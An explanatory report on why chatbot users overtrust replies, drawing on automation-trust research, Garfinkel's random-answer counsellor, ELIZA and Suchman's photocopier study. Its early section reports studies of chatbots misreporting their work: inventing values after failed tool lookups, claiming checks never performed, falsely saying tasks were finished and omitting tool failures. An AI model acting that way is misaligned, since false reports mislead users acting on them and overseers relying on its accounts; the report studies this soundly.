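# How users' background and expectations shape what they take a chatbot to mean, and how this leads to overtrust

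## What it means to misread a chatbot and to trust it too much

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, which developers first train to continue text and then tune to answer helpfully. People ask chatbots about medicines, contracts and train times, and they interpret the replies as they would any other text, based on what they already know and what they assume the writer was doing. That assumption is easy to get wrong with a chatbot. The problem is older than language models. Users of ELIZA, a simple conversational program from 1966, credited it with understanding it did not have. The problem matters more now that people act on chatbots' answers.

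This section uses one invented example throughout. Three customers each ask a shop's chatbot whether they can return a kettle, and each gets the reply "I've checked, and the refund applies." Ana thinks the program has looked up her order and compared its date with the returns policy, so she takes the reply as a report about a record. Ben imagines an employee who has looked into his case and whose word binds the shop, so he takes it as a promise. Chloe thinks the program has generated the sort of sentence that tends to follow a question like hers, so she takes it as a plausible guess that she still has to confirm. Which of them is right depends on facts about the shop's system that the reply doesn't contain.

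### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot produces its replies mainly by predicting text. The model takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. This procedure can produce a reply without anyone or anything opening an order record.

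A model with only this training might continue a customer's question with more questions, so developers tune it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning gets a model to produce a long internal chain of reasoning before it replies.

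The company that deploys the model then adds its own instructions in a system message, a text that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually doesn't see. A shop might include its returns policy, a name for the assistant, and a request for a friendly, definite tone.

A chatbot may have tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or the shop's order database. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the request and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a short chain. From the user's question *q*, the system message *s* and the available tools, the model produces a call *c*; the tool returns a result *z*; and the model produces its reply *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. The model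 generates the text of this reply even when *z* is a good record.

A model can therefore come to write "I've checked, and the refund applies" in several ways. It may have requested the order, received it and reported it correctly. It may have read the returns policy in the system message and never looked at the order. It may have requested the order, received something unusable and written the sentence anyway, or it may have requested nothing at all.

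Sethi and colleagues deliberately created the case of the unusable record. Their 1,024 questions ask for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level. The software forces the model to call the tool, and the tool always returns something useless. On the 688 questions that fell within the tools' stated purpose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions like those companies use, misreported the situation in 14.1% of replies. It either gave a value that the tool had not supplied or declined and cited a false reason, such as a lack of access. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's output marked the failure. It was zero when the output had an error status and 45.3% when the output had the status "ok" and a blacked-out value. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to state whether retrieval had worked before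 it answered, cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Since every lookup failed by design, these figures do not measure how often real customers meet such replies. They show that a chatbot can give a confident value after a failed lookup, and that whether it does so can depend on a line of instructions the customer never sees.

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested the case of the missing request by giving two models small tables in which one decisive entry was missing. The instructions stated that missing meant unknown, not false, and the models could get the entry with a single permitted call. Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer that the visible evidence could not support in 33 of 512 first responses, while Gemma 4 made the call all 512 times. The tasks are artificial and the result covers two particular set-ups. In a separate run of 64 such cases, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, 11 of which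 happened to be right. A customer like Ana who receives a lucky answer gets her refund and becomes more confident that the chatbot looks things up.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI figures for ordinary use. A grading model labelled ChatGPT replies from a sample of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Per 100,000 replies, about 207 misstated or invented a tool's output, and about 259 claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when they had not. In another 35, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. These rates are low, but someone who reads ten replies a day would see seven or eight misstated or invented tool results in a year, if such errors are spread evenly. The grading model also makes mistakes, and the sample left out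 business accounts and conversations with attached files. A shop's chatbot, perhaps a cheaper model with different instructions, could do better or much worse.

The rates also change from one model to the next, and sometimes they rise. GPT-5.2 misstated tool results 65 times per 100,000 replies, less than a third of GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, would falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Yet during internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had passed a computation and a check, although the model's own reasoning showed that it had performed neither. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test that sets a task needing web search while the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. Ana would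 benefit from this improvement if her shop runs Astra, but she can't tell from the reply whether it does.

### Reading, believing and acting

A customer who asks a chatbot about returning a kettle interprets the reply, believes it or doesn't, and posts the kettle or doesn't. People often confuse these three steps. Ana can read "I've checked" as a lookup and still doubt the result. Chloe can read it as generated text and believe it anyway, because she knows the shop is generous with returns. Ben may believe every word and do nothing, since a cheap kettle isn't worth the queue at the post office. Another customer may have no opinion about the chatbot and post the kettle because the deadline is tonight. A better explanation of how the system works could therefore change Ana's behaviour, but it wouldn't change what the customer facing the deadline does.

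Ana, Ben and Chloe start with different mental models, meaning a user's working idea of how the system produces its answers and what it can do. Most of the other terms come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They define misuse as overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use a machine that would have helped, often after a run of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effects on the people who must work alongside the machine.

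*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude: a person expects another person or a machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Lee and See drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

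Trust in a chatbot is the belief that its answers are dependable for a given purpose, and reliance is acting on an answer. Either can occur without the other. Overtrust means believing a system is more dependable than it is for the task at hand, and undertrust is the reverse. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

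Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often those answers are right. A user who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety are correct. If 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, someone who is 80% sure of every answer is also well calibrated, but that is of little use if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Lee and See describe this weakness as poor resolution. They also consider how specific trust is, such as whether a customer trusts a shop's chatbot equally on opening hours and on refunds.

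Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer when the user could have done better by checking it or deciding alone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and that people seldom intend it. One of their examples is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. They also note that the term fits language models less neatly than older machines, because an answer can be partly right or can concern a personal choice with no agreed standard of correctness. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other available evidence. Ben shows automation bias if he has the printed policy in his hand, with its 14-day limit, and on day 20 still takes the chatbot's word that the refund applies.

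In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) doubt that a vocabulary made for trained operators suits people who use a shop's chatbot. An operator in a control room gets training and written procedures, knows roughly what the machine cannot do, and learns to trust it by watching it perform. A chatbot's user usually gets none of this, and Gulati and Oliver argue that the user's trust comes from fluent wording, a human manner and convenience. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial automation. They base this conclusion on the psychology of bias and did not measure the difference.

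Lee and See's account helps explain how this could happen. They argue that trust rests on information about performance (how well the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and that people fill gaps in one from what they know of another. A pilot can draw on hundreds of hours of performance, but Ana has seen only one reply and has filled in the process from the words "I've checked".

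### When an unchecked answer is worth acting on

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, earlier work models reliance as a decision that depends on how likely the user thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and what is at stake. A simple rule covers the case in which the alternative is to do nothing. Let *B* be the gain from acting on an answer that is right, *C* the loss from acting on one that is wrong, and *p* the chance that it is right. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected result of acting is then

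*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose Ana orders a better kettle straight away and counts on the refund to pay for it. She gains 1 unit if the reply is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so the threshold for *p* is 4/5, or 0.8. Ana believes *p* is 0.9, so she expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 and goes ahead. If *p* is actually 0.7, the expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, a loss.

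A sensible user can end up with a gap of that size. Suppose the chatbot's answers about refunds are right 90% of the time after a successful lookup and 50% of the time without one, and only half of its "I've checked" replies follow a successful lookup. The true *p* for such a reply is then 0.7. Ana assumes they all follow a successful lookup, so she estimates 0.9. She is right about how accurate the answers are after a lookup, and her error comes entirely from her mental model of the chatbot.

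Knowing that a chatbot generates text does not by itself tell a user how far to trust it. Chloe assumes that no lookup ever happens, so she puts *p* at 0.5 and keeps her money, which is the better decision at this shop. But if the shop repairs its system so that a successful lookup precedes every such reply, the true value of *p* rises to 0.9, and Chloe forgoes an expected 0.5 each time she keeps her money.

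In this scheme, overtrust does harm only when the threshold lies between what the user believes and what is true. A customer who is 99% sure of answers that are right 85% of the time makes the same choice as a well-calibrated customer, as long as the threshold stays at 0.8. If *C* rises to 19, the threshold becomes 0.95, and the same overconfidence leads to a bad choice. Trust that is harmless when a user asks about opening hours can therefore be dangerous when they ask about a drug dose.

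Too high an estimate also makes checking seem wasteful. Suppose a phone call to the shop takes time and effort worth 0.5 but tells Ana whether the refund is real, and she buys the new kettle only if it is. With the true *p* of 0.7, calling first is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, while buying at once is worth −0.5. By Ana's estimate of 0.9, calling is worth 0.4 and buying at once is worth 0.5, so she buys without calling.

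Few people put numbers on any of this, and many answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong. The rule is still useful because it shows how misreading affects the decision. A wrong idea of what the chatbot did changes the user's estimate of *p*, which determines whether the user acts, checks or leaves the matter alone. The rest of this report is about which assumptions lead users to overestimate *p*.

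## How listeners supply the meaning: the yes/no counsellor and ELIZA

People who ask a question tend to hear whatever comes next as the answer. They assume that the other party understood the question and chose words to convey a meaning. This assumption is usually right, and conversation would be very slow without it, but it also lets people find advice, tact or insight in replies that contain none. A sociologist demonstrated this in the 1950s with a fake counsellor, and a computer scientist observed it again in the 1960s with ELIZA.

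### Advice from a table of random numbers

In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, a paper he wrote in 1959, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (2019) described an experiment in which ten undergraduates received random answers from an experimenter they took for a student counsellor in training. The students believed that a psychiatry department was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy. Each one described a serious personal problem and then asked at least ten yes/no questions. The experimenter answered over an intercom from an adjoining room, reading out yeses and noes taken from a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student pulled out a plug so that the supposed counsellor couldn't listen, and recorded comments on tape.

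All ten students got through their questions without difficulty and could summarise and assess the advice afterwards. One was a young Jewish man whose father seemed unhappy that he was dating a gentile girl. He asked whether he should go on seeing her, and the answer was no. He thought that an outsider could perhaps see things he couldn't. Two questions later he asked whether he should still date her if his father gave permission without meaning it. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he supposed that the counsellor didn't quite know what his father was like. Near the end he asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about the religious difference or keep it from them. The answer was no, which doesn't fit an either/or question, but he agreed with it and took it to mean that the children should know. "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations,"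 he said afterwards, but he still thought the answers helpful.

Another student wanted to know whether to switch from physics to mathematics. He took the answers to mean that he could improve his study habits and get a physics degree, and a few questions later that he could do neither. He asked whether he should leave university, got a yes, and concluded that continuing to work for a degree was foolish. He gathered that he should take a commission in the Air Force instead, though he didn't know how he would get one.

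The first nine answers in the two transcripts are identical: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. One student took them as an outsider's view of his family, and the other took them as a verdict on his career.

When an answer didn't fit, the students sometimes waited for later answers to make sense of it. At other times they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or didn't know enough about the problem. They also blamed their own wording and asked again, or reinterpreted their original question so that the reply answered it well. They credited the counsellor with their own thoughts, too. The physics student asked whether he should come to school every night to study, heard "My answer is no", and reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study. All the students were surprised afterwards at how much of the advice they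 had supplied themselves.

Garfinkel called this habit the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A listener treats each remark as a sign of some underlying pattern, such as a course of advice, and then uses the pattern to decide what each remark means. Because the pattern and the remarks support each other, the interpretation is hard to dislodge, and even suspicion seldom dislodged it. More students wondered whether they were being tricked than tested the idea, and their doubts faded when the answers made sense, especially when they matched what the student already preferred to do. Students who did suspect deception interpreted the answers as a pattern of deceit, and found it very hard to grasp that the answers were unrelated to the questions.

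Garfinkel studied only ten students and had no comparison group with a real counsellor. He called the exercise a demonstration, which exaggerated an everyday habit in order to examine it. The students also had good reason for their assumption, because the experimenter had promised them a counsellor who would do his best. Still, the transcripts show that an intelligent person can hold a long and apparently sensible consultation even when the answers are chosen without any knowledge of the problem.

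In 1963 Garfinkel set out the expectations that make such patience normal, which he called Trust Conditions. Each person in a conversation assumes that the others follow the same rules, and that they assume the same of him. People may bend the rules as they go along, and they let an unclear remark pass in the hope that a later one will explain it. They also treat a partner as competent until the partner's conduct proves otherwise. "Trust" here means a presumption that people must make in order to talk at all, before they have any evidence that the answers are dependable. But it can become belief in the answers, as it did for the physics student, who presumed that his counsellor was making sense and came out thinking that he should leave university.

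### How ELIZA composed a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built ELIZA, a program that could reply with more than yes or no. His 1966 paper *ELIZA* explained how the program worked, which he hoped would make it seem less magical. ELIZA was a general text processor, and a separate script contained the words to look for and the rules for using them. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by repeating their own words back to them.

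Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me." The program scans the sentence from left to right for keywords. Keywords can have ranks, and one with a higher rank takes precedence. In this sentence the keyword is "you", and the program tries the decomposition rules that belong to it. A decomposition rule is a template, such as

(0 YOU 0 ME)

in which 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits the template and falls into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply:

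(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle "It seems that you envy me" and "It seems that you blorp me" the same way, because neither rule depends on what the third part means.

A few other techniques kept the conversation going. The program swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your". It used every reassembly rule for a template before repeating one. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed either an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on" or a reply from a small memory. It had prepared these stored replies from some of the user's earlier sentences containing "my", and they began with phrases such as "Earlier you said your".

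ELIZA's role as a therapist also led users to read meaning into its replies. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A customer who heard the same remark from a travel agent would doubt the agent's competence. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. He stressed that the patient is the one who assumes there is a purpose, and that this may be an illusion even with a human therapist.

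Users also had instructions that made the program look better. Weizenbaum's 1967 paper *Contextual Understanding by Computers* describes how newcomers to DOCTOR had to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to a real one, and never step out of the role. When someone did, the replies quickly got worse. These users knew they were pretending to be patients, and how good ELIZA seemed depended on how well they played the part.

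### The one reply that looks back

The conversation that made ELIZA famous begins with a woman typing that men are all alike. The program responds, "In what way". She types that they are always bugging "us" about something, and it prompts her for a specific example. She answers that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program repeats this with the pronouns changed. When she adds that he says she is depressed, it prints that it is sorry to hear that. Later she mentions her mother, and it prompts her to talk about her family.

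Weizenbaum pointed out in 1967 that any continuity a reader finds in this dialogue, apart from the last reply, is "entirely illusionary". The therapist seems to lead the patient, as a skilled interviewer would, from a generalisation to an example, then to a feeling, and then to her parents. But each reply except the last depends only on the line just before it. The word "always" is enough to trigger the request for an example, because Weizenbaum wrote his rules on the assumption that people who talk in universals have a particular case in mind. The word "mother" is tagged as family, which triggers the question about the family. If a reader covers everything except one of these lines and the reply to it, the reply fits just as well.

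Some of ELIZA's apparent tact as a therapist has the same origin. At one point the woman types that ELIZA isn't very aggressive but doesn't want her to notice it. ELIZA asks what makes her think it is not very aggressive, and doesn't respond to the more pointed half of her sentence. A therapist might do this deliberately, but ELIZA did it because a rule kept some words and dropped the rest.

The last reply is the exception. The woman says that her father is afraid of everybody, and the program asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. She answers "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. Many readers probably find this the cleverest moment in the dialogue, since the therapist appears to have noticed that the boyfriend is a bully too. The program did retrieve a sentence from the start of the conversation, but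 it went to its memory only because "Bullies" contained no keyword, so the reader supplies the connection between bullies and the boyfriend.

The dialogue is also polished. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the published versions with one from March 1965 in MIT's archives. In the archived version, the woman hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they wonder whether the "young lady" was a single person. The dialogue therefore shows how well such replies can read at their best, but gives little idea of an average session.

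By 1967 the program did a small part of the interpretation it had previously left to the user. In a newer version of DOCTOR, the word "because" set up a context for the next line. If the user then typed "Maybe" in reply to "Is that the real reason", the program treated it as a no and asked for a better reason. A few lines later, in a different context, it treated "Maybe" as a yes. Weizenbaum also wrote a script for simple geometry. When he asked for the area of a ball, the program first proposed to treat the ball as a circle and, after he typed no, as a sphere. He wanted later programs to reveal their misunderstandings, as this one did, because DOCTOR had worked by concealing them.

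### How much a feeling of being understood proves

Listeners presume that a reply has a purpose, and they keep presuming it as long as they can find a purpose that fits. As these cases show, a source that understands nothing can produce replies that fit, so a user's feeling of being understood is weak evidence that the chatbot has understood.

Garfinkel's students assumed the answers had a purpose, but they thought a person was giving them. It is less clear what people assume when they know they are dealing with a machine. The usual example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew what it was. When she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. A more modest explanation is that she was typing something private and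 did not want him to watch, as people want privacy when they write in a diary without supposing that it understands them.

Bobrow's *A Turing Test Passed* describes a case at the computing firm Bolt Beranek and Newman in which the user had not been told to play a part. A vice-president came in one Saturday morning, hoping to use a computer for a demonstration. He found a note on the teletype explaining how to type messages, and he thought the replies from a version of ELIZA came from Bobrow. Because he didn't know he was typing to a program, his mistake doesn't show whether people read meaning into the output of something they know is a machine. Lucy Suchman later provided better evidence when she watched first-time users treat the displays of an office photocopier as responses to what they had just done.

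Users can also stop presuming that the replies have a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that users will not defend the illusion "against all odds". An odd reply may at first raise the partner's standing, because the user looks for a deeper reason behind it. But if the user's excuses for the partner multiply and contradict each other, the user may decide that the partner isn't so clever after all. Some of Garfinkel's students came close to this. Those who grew suspicious were unwilling to continue for a while, and the physics student twice asked whether the counsellor was still there. How much a user will tolerate surely depends on the partner's role. A therapist may change the subject, but users won't excuse a shop's chatbot for long if it answers questions about products with questions about their family.

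Replies made without understanding can still fit a conversation. Garfinkel's answers came from random numbers, and ELIZA's came from rules that anyone can inspect. But both set-ups made fitting easy. A yes or a no suits almost any question, and most of ELIZA's replies were questions or echoes, which can hardly be false. If a definite statement such as "You ordered the kettle on 3 March" is wrong, it is much harder to fit into the conversation, at least for a customer who remembers the date.

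*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (Riehm, 2026) builds a theory on that difference. It distinguishes feeling understood from demonstrated understanding, which consists of statements about a person that are definite enough for that person to check and correct. "You are someone who needs honesty" doesn't qualify, because it is true of nearly anyone. ELIZA never made a definite claim about its users, so by this standard it demonstrated no understanding, even when they felt understood. The theory is mainly about human couples, and its predictions have not yet been tested.

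The strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. Let *U* mean that the partner understands and *F* that the user feels understood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the partner understands, given the feeling, are

odds(*U* | *F*) = odds(*U*) × P(*F* | *U*) / P(*F* | not *U*).

Suppose a partner who understands gives the user the feeling of being understood 90% of the time, and one who doesn't understand does so 60% of the time. The feeling is then 1.5 times as likely with a partner who understands, so a user who was 50% sure that the partner understands should become only 60% sure. The absence of the feeling is four times as likely with a partner who doesn't understand, so it should lower the user's confidence from 50% to 20%. In this example, a breakdown is therefore more informative than a smooth conversation. A test that a partner who doesn't understand rarely passes would be better than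 either. If a partner who understands passes it 80% of the time and one who doesn't passes it 5% of the time, a pass should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 94%.

These percentages are invented. Garfinkel and Weizenbaum showed that the feeling can arise without understanding, but neither compared how often it arises with understanding and without it. Their work justifies calling the feeling weak evidence, but not ignoring it altogether.

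In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, which is harder than keeping up a conversation. A year later he applied a looser standard. He observed that people feel understood when a partner asks relevant questions and finally solves their problem, and he thought his programs had understood what people typed in this everyday sense. He also thought that no test is completely reliable even between humans, because nobody shares another person's whole experience, and that understanding is always good enough for some purposes and not for others. His geometry script could handle a request for the area of a ball well enough to calculate it, but DOCTOR could not resolve a woman's worries about her boyfriend.

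Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that important decisions increasingly depended on computer output, and that the people responsible for them had to judge whether to believe it. He called for research into the credibility of machine output, and suggested making ELIZA's replies gradually worse to find the point at which people stop believing them. He also proposed studying how what people hear about their partner beforehand affects them. He outlined experiments on misunderstanding but never carried them out. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for such experiments and never meant to invent the chatbot. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) likewise reject the popular view that ELIZA was just a simple pattern-matching therapist.

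Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch of Massachusetts General Hospital had people converse with ELIZA and published their work in 1967. The program appealed to them because it applies the same rules to everyone, whereas a human interviewer adapts to each person. In one of their extracts, a subject reports feeling very depressed, then explains that the feelings usually start at the prospect of going to work. The program responds each time with a request to hear more. Shrager recounts that the researchers found plausible conversations often led to disputes about the computer's supposed intelligence, which they regarded as a distraction. Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes printouts of the subjects' sessions that survived among Garfinkel's papers. The team knows of no other conversations between the original program and real people, so ELIZA's reputation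 for fooling its users rests largely on anecdotes and one edited dialogue.

### Delusion or ordinary competence

In 1967 Weizenbaum told the story of the secretary as a sign of ELIZA's success, but by 1976 he had taken a darker view of the program. In the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Riehm cautions that Weizenbaum's 1976 account is a recollection and not a record of observations. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing in 1995, as defining the ELIZA effect as people's susceptibility to reading far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together. Weizenbaum and Hofstadter both place the fault in what users believe about the machine.

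Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and he saw nothing abnormal in its users. He told the researchers there that the program supplies one half of each exchange, and that nobody can say what it is doing until a person supplies the other half. People supply the other half in the same way when they talk to each other. Shrager agrees that the illusion comes from interpretation, which people do all the time and could not manage without. He adds that mistaken interpretations are common and usually easy to correct. *Beyond humanism* also objects to calling users deluded, citing present-day companion chatbots. Most of these openly advertise that they are artificial, and people form relationships with them anyway, so these users have not mistaken a machine for a person.

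The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the trouble is a false belief about machines, explaining the machine should correct it. Weizenbaum hoped so in 1966, when he wrote that a program's "magic crumbles away" once an observer understands its workings. If the trouble is normal interpretation, an explanation may change what people conclude, but they will still find meaning in the sentences. Someone who knows every rule in the DOCTOR script can still be moved by the exchange about bullies.

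Garfinkel's account better explains how the impression arises. The habits that misled his students would have served them well with a real counsellor. But a normal process can still end in a false belief, and the physics student wrongly thought that someone had weighed his prospects. Weizenbaum had good reason to be alarmed by that kind of mistake, even if "delusional" was the wrong word for it.

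### What carries over to large language models

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages without seeing the things they write about, then starts answering in place of one of them. It can get by with small talk for some time because the person at the other end makes sense of its replies. It fails when that person says a bear is attacking and asks how to fend it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that readers supply the coherence they find in the models' text.

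They were right that readers presume a purpose and fill in what the words leave out, and that applies to any chatbot. The claim about coherence has held up less well. Shrager wrote in April 2024 that language models are essentially "as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation takes a new direction or refers back to something earlier. That is no longer true. A user can mention a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation about a dinner party, ask for a dessert near the end, and get one without nuts. Models also write software that runs and mathematical proofs that pass a computer check. A proof checker does not fill in gaps as a reader might, so the reader's generosity cannot explain why the proofs pass. Today's models often draw valid conclusions from what a user types, which ELIZA had almost no capacity to do.

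Bender and Koller could answer that such successes still fall short of meaning as they define it, which ties words to what a speaker intends to communicate. But their argument is about training on form alone, so it doesn't neatly cover the many current models that also train on images and on the results of their own actions. The dispute over the word "understanding" may go on for a long time. The narrower question for a user deciding whether to act on an answer is how likely it is to be right.

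Users of current models therefore supply less of the meaning than ELIZA's users did, but their contribution is harder to notice. ELIZA's replies soon went wrong when a user stopped playing the patient. Someone who uses a current model may go for weeks without seeing a reply that seems wrong, and many of the good replies are real evidence of ability. The risk is that the user also takes them as evidence of abilities they don't demonstrate.

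Suppose Ana tells the shop's chatbot that her kettle leaks at the lid, that she bought it nine days ago and that she has thrown away the box. The chatbot correctly works out that she has five days left to return it, takes the missing box into account and asks a sensible question about the leak. Then it writes, "I've checked, and the refund applies." Ana has good grounds to think that it has followed the conversation, but it could have handled these details equally well without opening her order. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and her good impression of the chatbot should barely change her estimate of whether it looked up the order.

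## Assuming that the machine knows the user's situation

Ana's chatbot had information about the leaking lid, the nine days and the missing box because she had typed it in. A shop assistant at the counter could also have seen limescale in the kettle, noticed that the receipt came from another branch, and guessed from Ana's suitcase that she wouldn't be back the following week. People talking face to face constantly rely on facts like these without mentioning them, and they often do the same with a machine that doesn't have them.

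### What speakers leave out

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term common ground for what two speakers know they share and can therefore leave unsaid. It includes what both can see, what they have already told each other, and what anyone from their town or trade would know. Speakers maintain common ground as they talk, through a process called grounding. For example, one speaker asks which Tuesday the other means, gets an answer, nods, and moves on once they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

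The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond what the words say. According to his cooperative principle, people assume that each contribution is the one the conversation needs at that point. Under the principle's four maxims, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say what they believe and have grounds for (quality), stick to what is relevant (relation) and put it clearly (manner).

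In Grice's best-known example, a driver tells a passer-by that she is out of petrol, and he replies that there is a garage round the corner. She concludes that the garage is open, although he hasn't said so. Her reasoning, which she probably doesn't notice, is roughly that he has heard her problem and wants to help, and a closed garage would be no help. She assumes he would have told her if he thought it was closed, so she infers that he thinks it is open. He could cancel the conclusion without contradicting himself by adding "but it shuts at six".

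The driver's conclusion that the garage is open depends on what the passer-by knows. He is standing in the same street at the same hour, and he may have walked past the garage a minute ago. A chatbot can produce the same sentence from a map that has no opening hours. The driver's reasoning still feels sound, but it assumes that the speaker would have told her if the garage were closed, and the chatbot doesn't have the information to do that.

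What a speaker doesn't mention can matter more than what he does. Suppose a visibly pregnant woman asks a pharmacist about a medicine, there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe in pregnancy, and the pharmacist would warn her in 95% of the cases where it is. If he gives no warning, the chance that the medicine is unsafe falls to

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1%. A chatbot that doesn't know she is pregnant, and gives no general warning either, would be equally silent whether the medicine was safe or not, so the chance stays at 20%. Many chatbots do add general warnings for pregnant women, people with kidney disease and so on. That helps, but it leaves the user to pick out the one that applies to her, which the pharmacist would have done by looking.

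### An expert system on a photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied this gap at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she filmed people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system". She published the work as a report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987, and revised it in 2007 as *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. All the users were new to the system, and many worked in pairs, which suited her because people working together tell each other what they think is going on.

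The system asked about the job, chose a plan for it, and displayed the instructions a few at a time. The last instruction on each display called for an action that sensors could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing Start, and that action brought up the next display. The sensors registered only these actions, not the users' talk, their puzzled looks or their search for the right part. Suchman therefore set out her transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, what it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it. She could usually tell what the users were trying to do from the behavior that the machine couldn't detect.

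One kind of failure was the false alarm, in which users saw trouble that wasn't there. Two people wanted five copies of a bound document. The machine could make the set only from loose pages, so it first had to produce a single loose copy of each page. When one sheet came out, one of the users objected, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." The procedure was going as planned, and the display showed the next instruction, but the users thought they had failed. After a long pause, one asked what they should do, a question the machine had no way to register.

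In the opposite failure, which Suchman called a garden path, users make a mistake but carry on because nothing looks wrong. In her main example, two people wanted four copies of each page of a three-page document. They seem not to have read the instruction to load all the pages at once, probably because older copiers took one page at a time and they thought they knew what to do.

| What the users did | What the sensors registered | What the display showed |
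|---|---|---|
| Loaded page 1 only | A document in the feeder | Press Start |
| Pressed Start and got four copies of page 1 | A finished job | Copies made; remove the originals |
| Took out page 1 and put in page 2 | An empty feeder, then a document in it | Remove the copies, then remove the originals again |
| Waited for the machine to go on | A document still in the feeder | Remove the originals |

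After the first four copies, one user asked, "So it made four of the first?" A colleague who knew the machine would have spotted the mistake at once. The user looked at the display, saw that the copies had been made, and said "Okay." When the instruction to remove the original reappeared, she interpreted it to fit what she had already done, which was to move the original and put in the second page. By then she was waiting for the machine to act, but its program would not continue until the feeder was empty.

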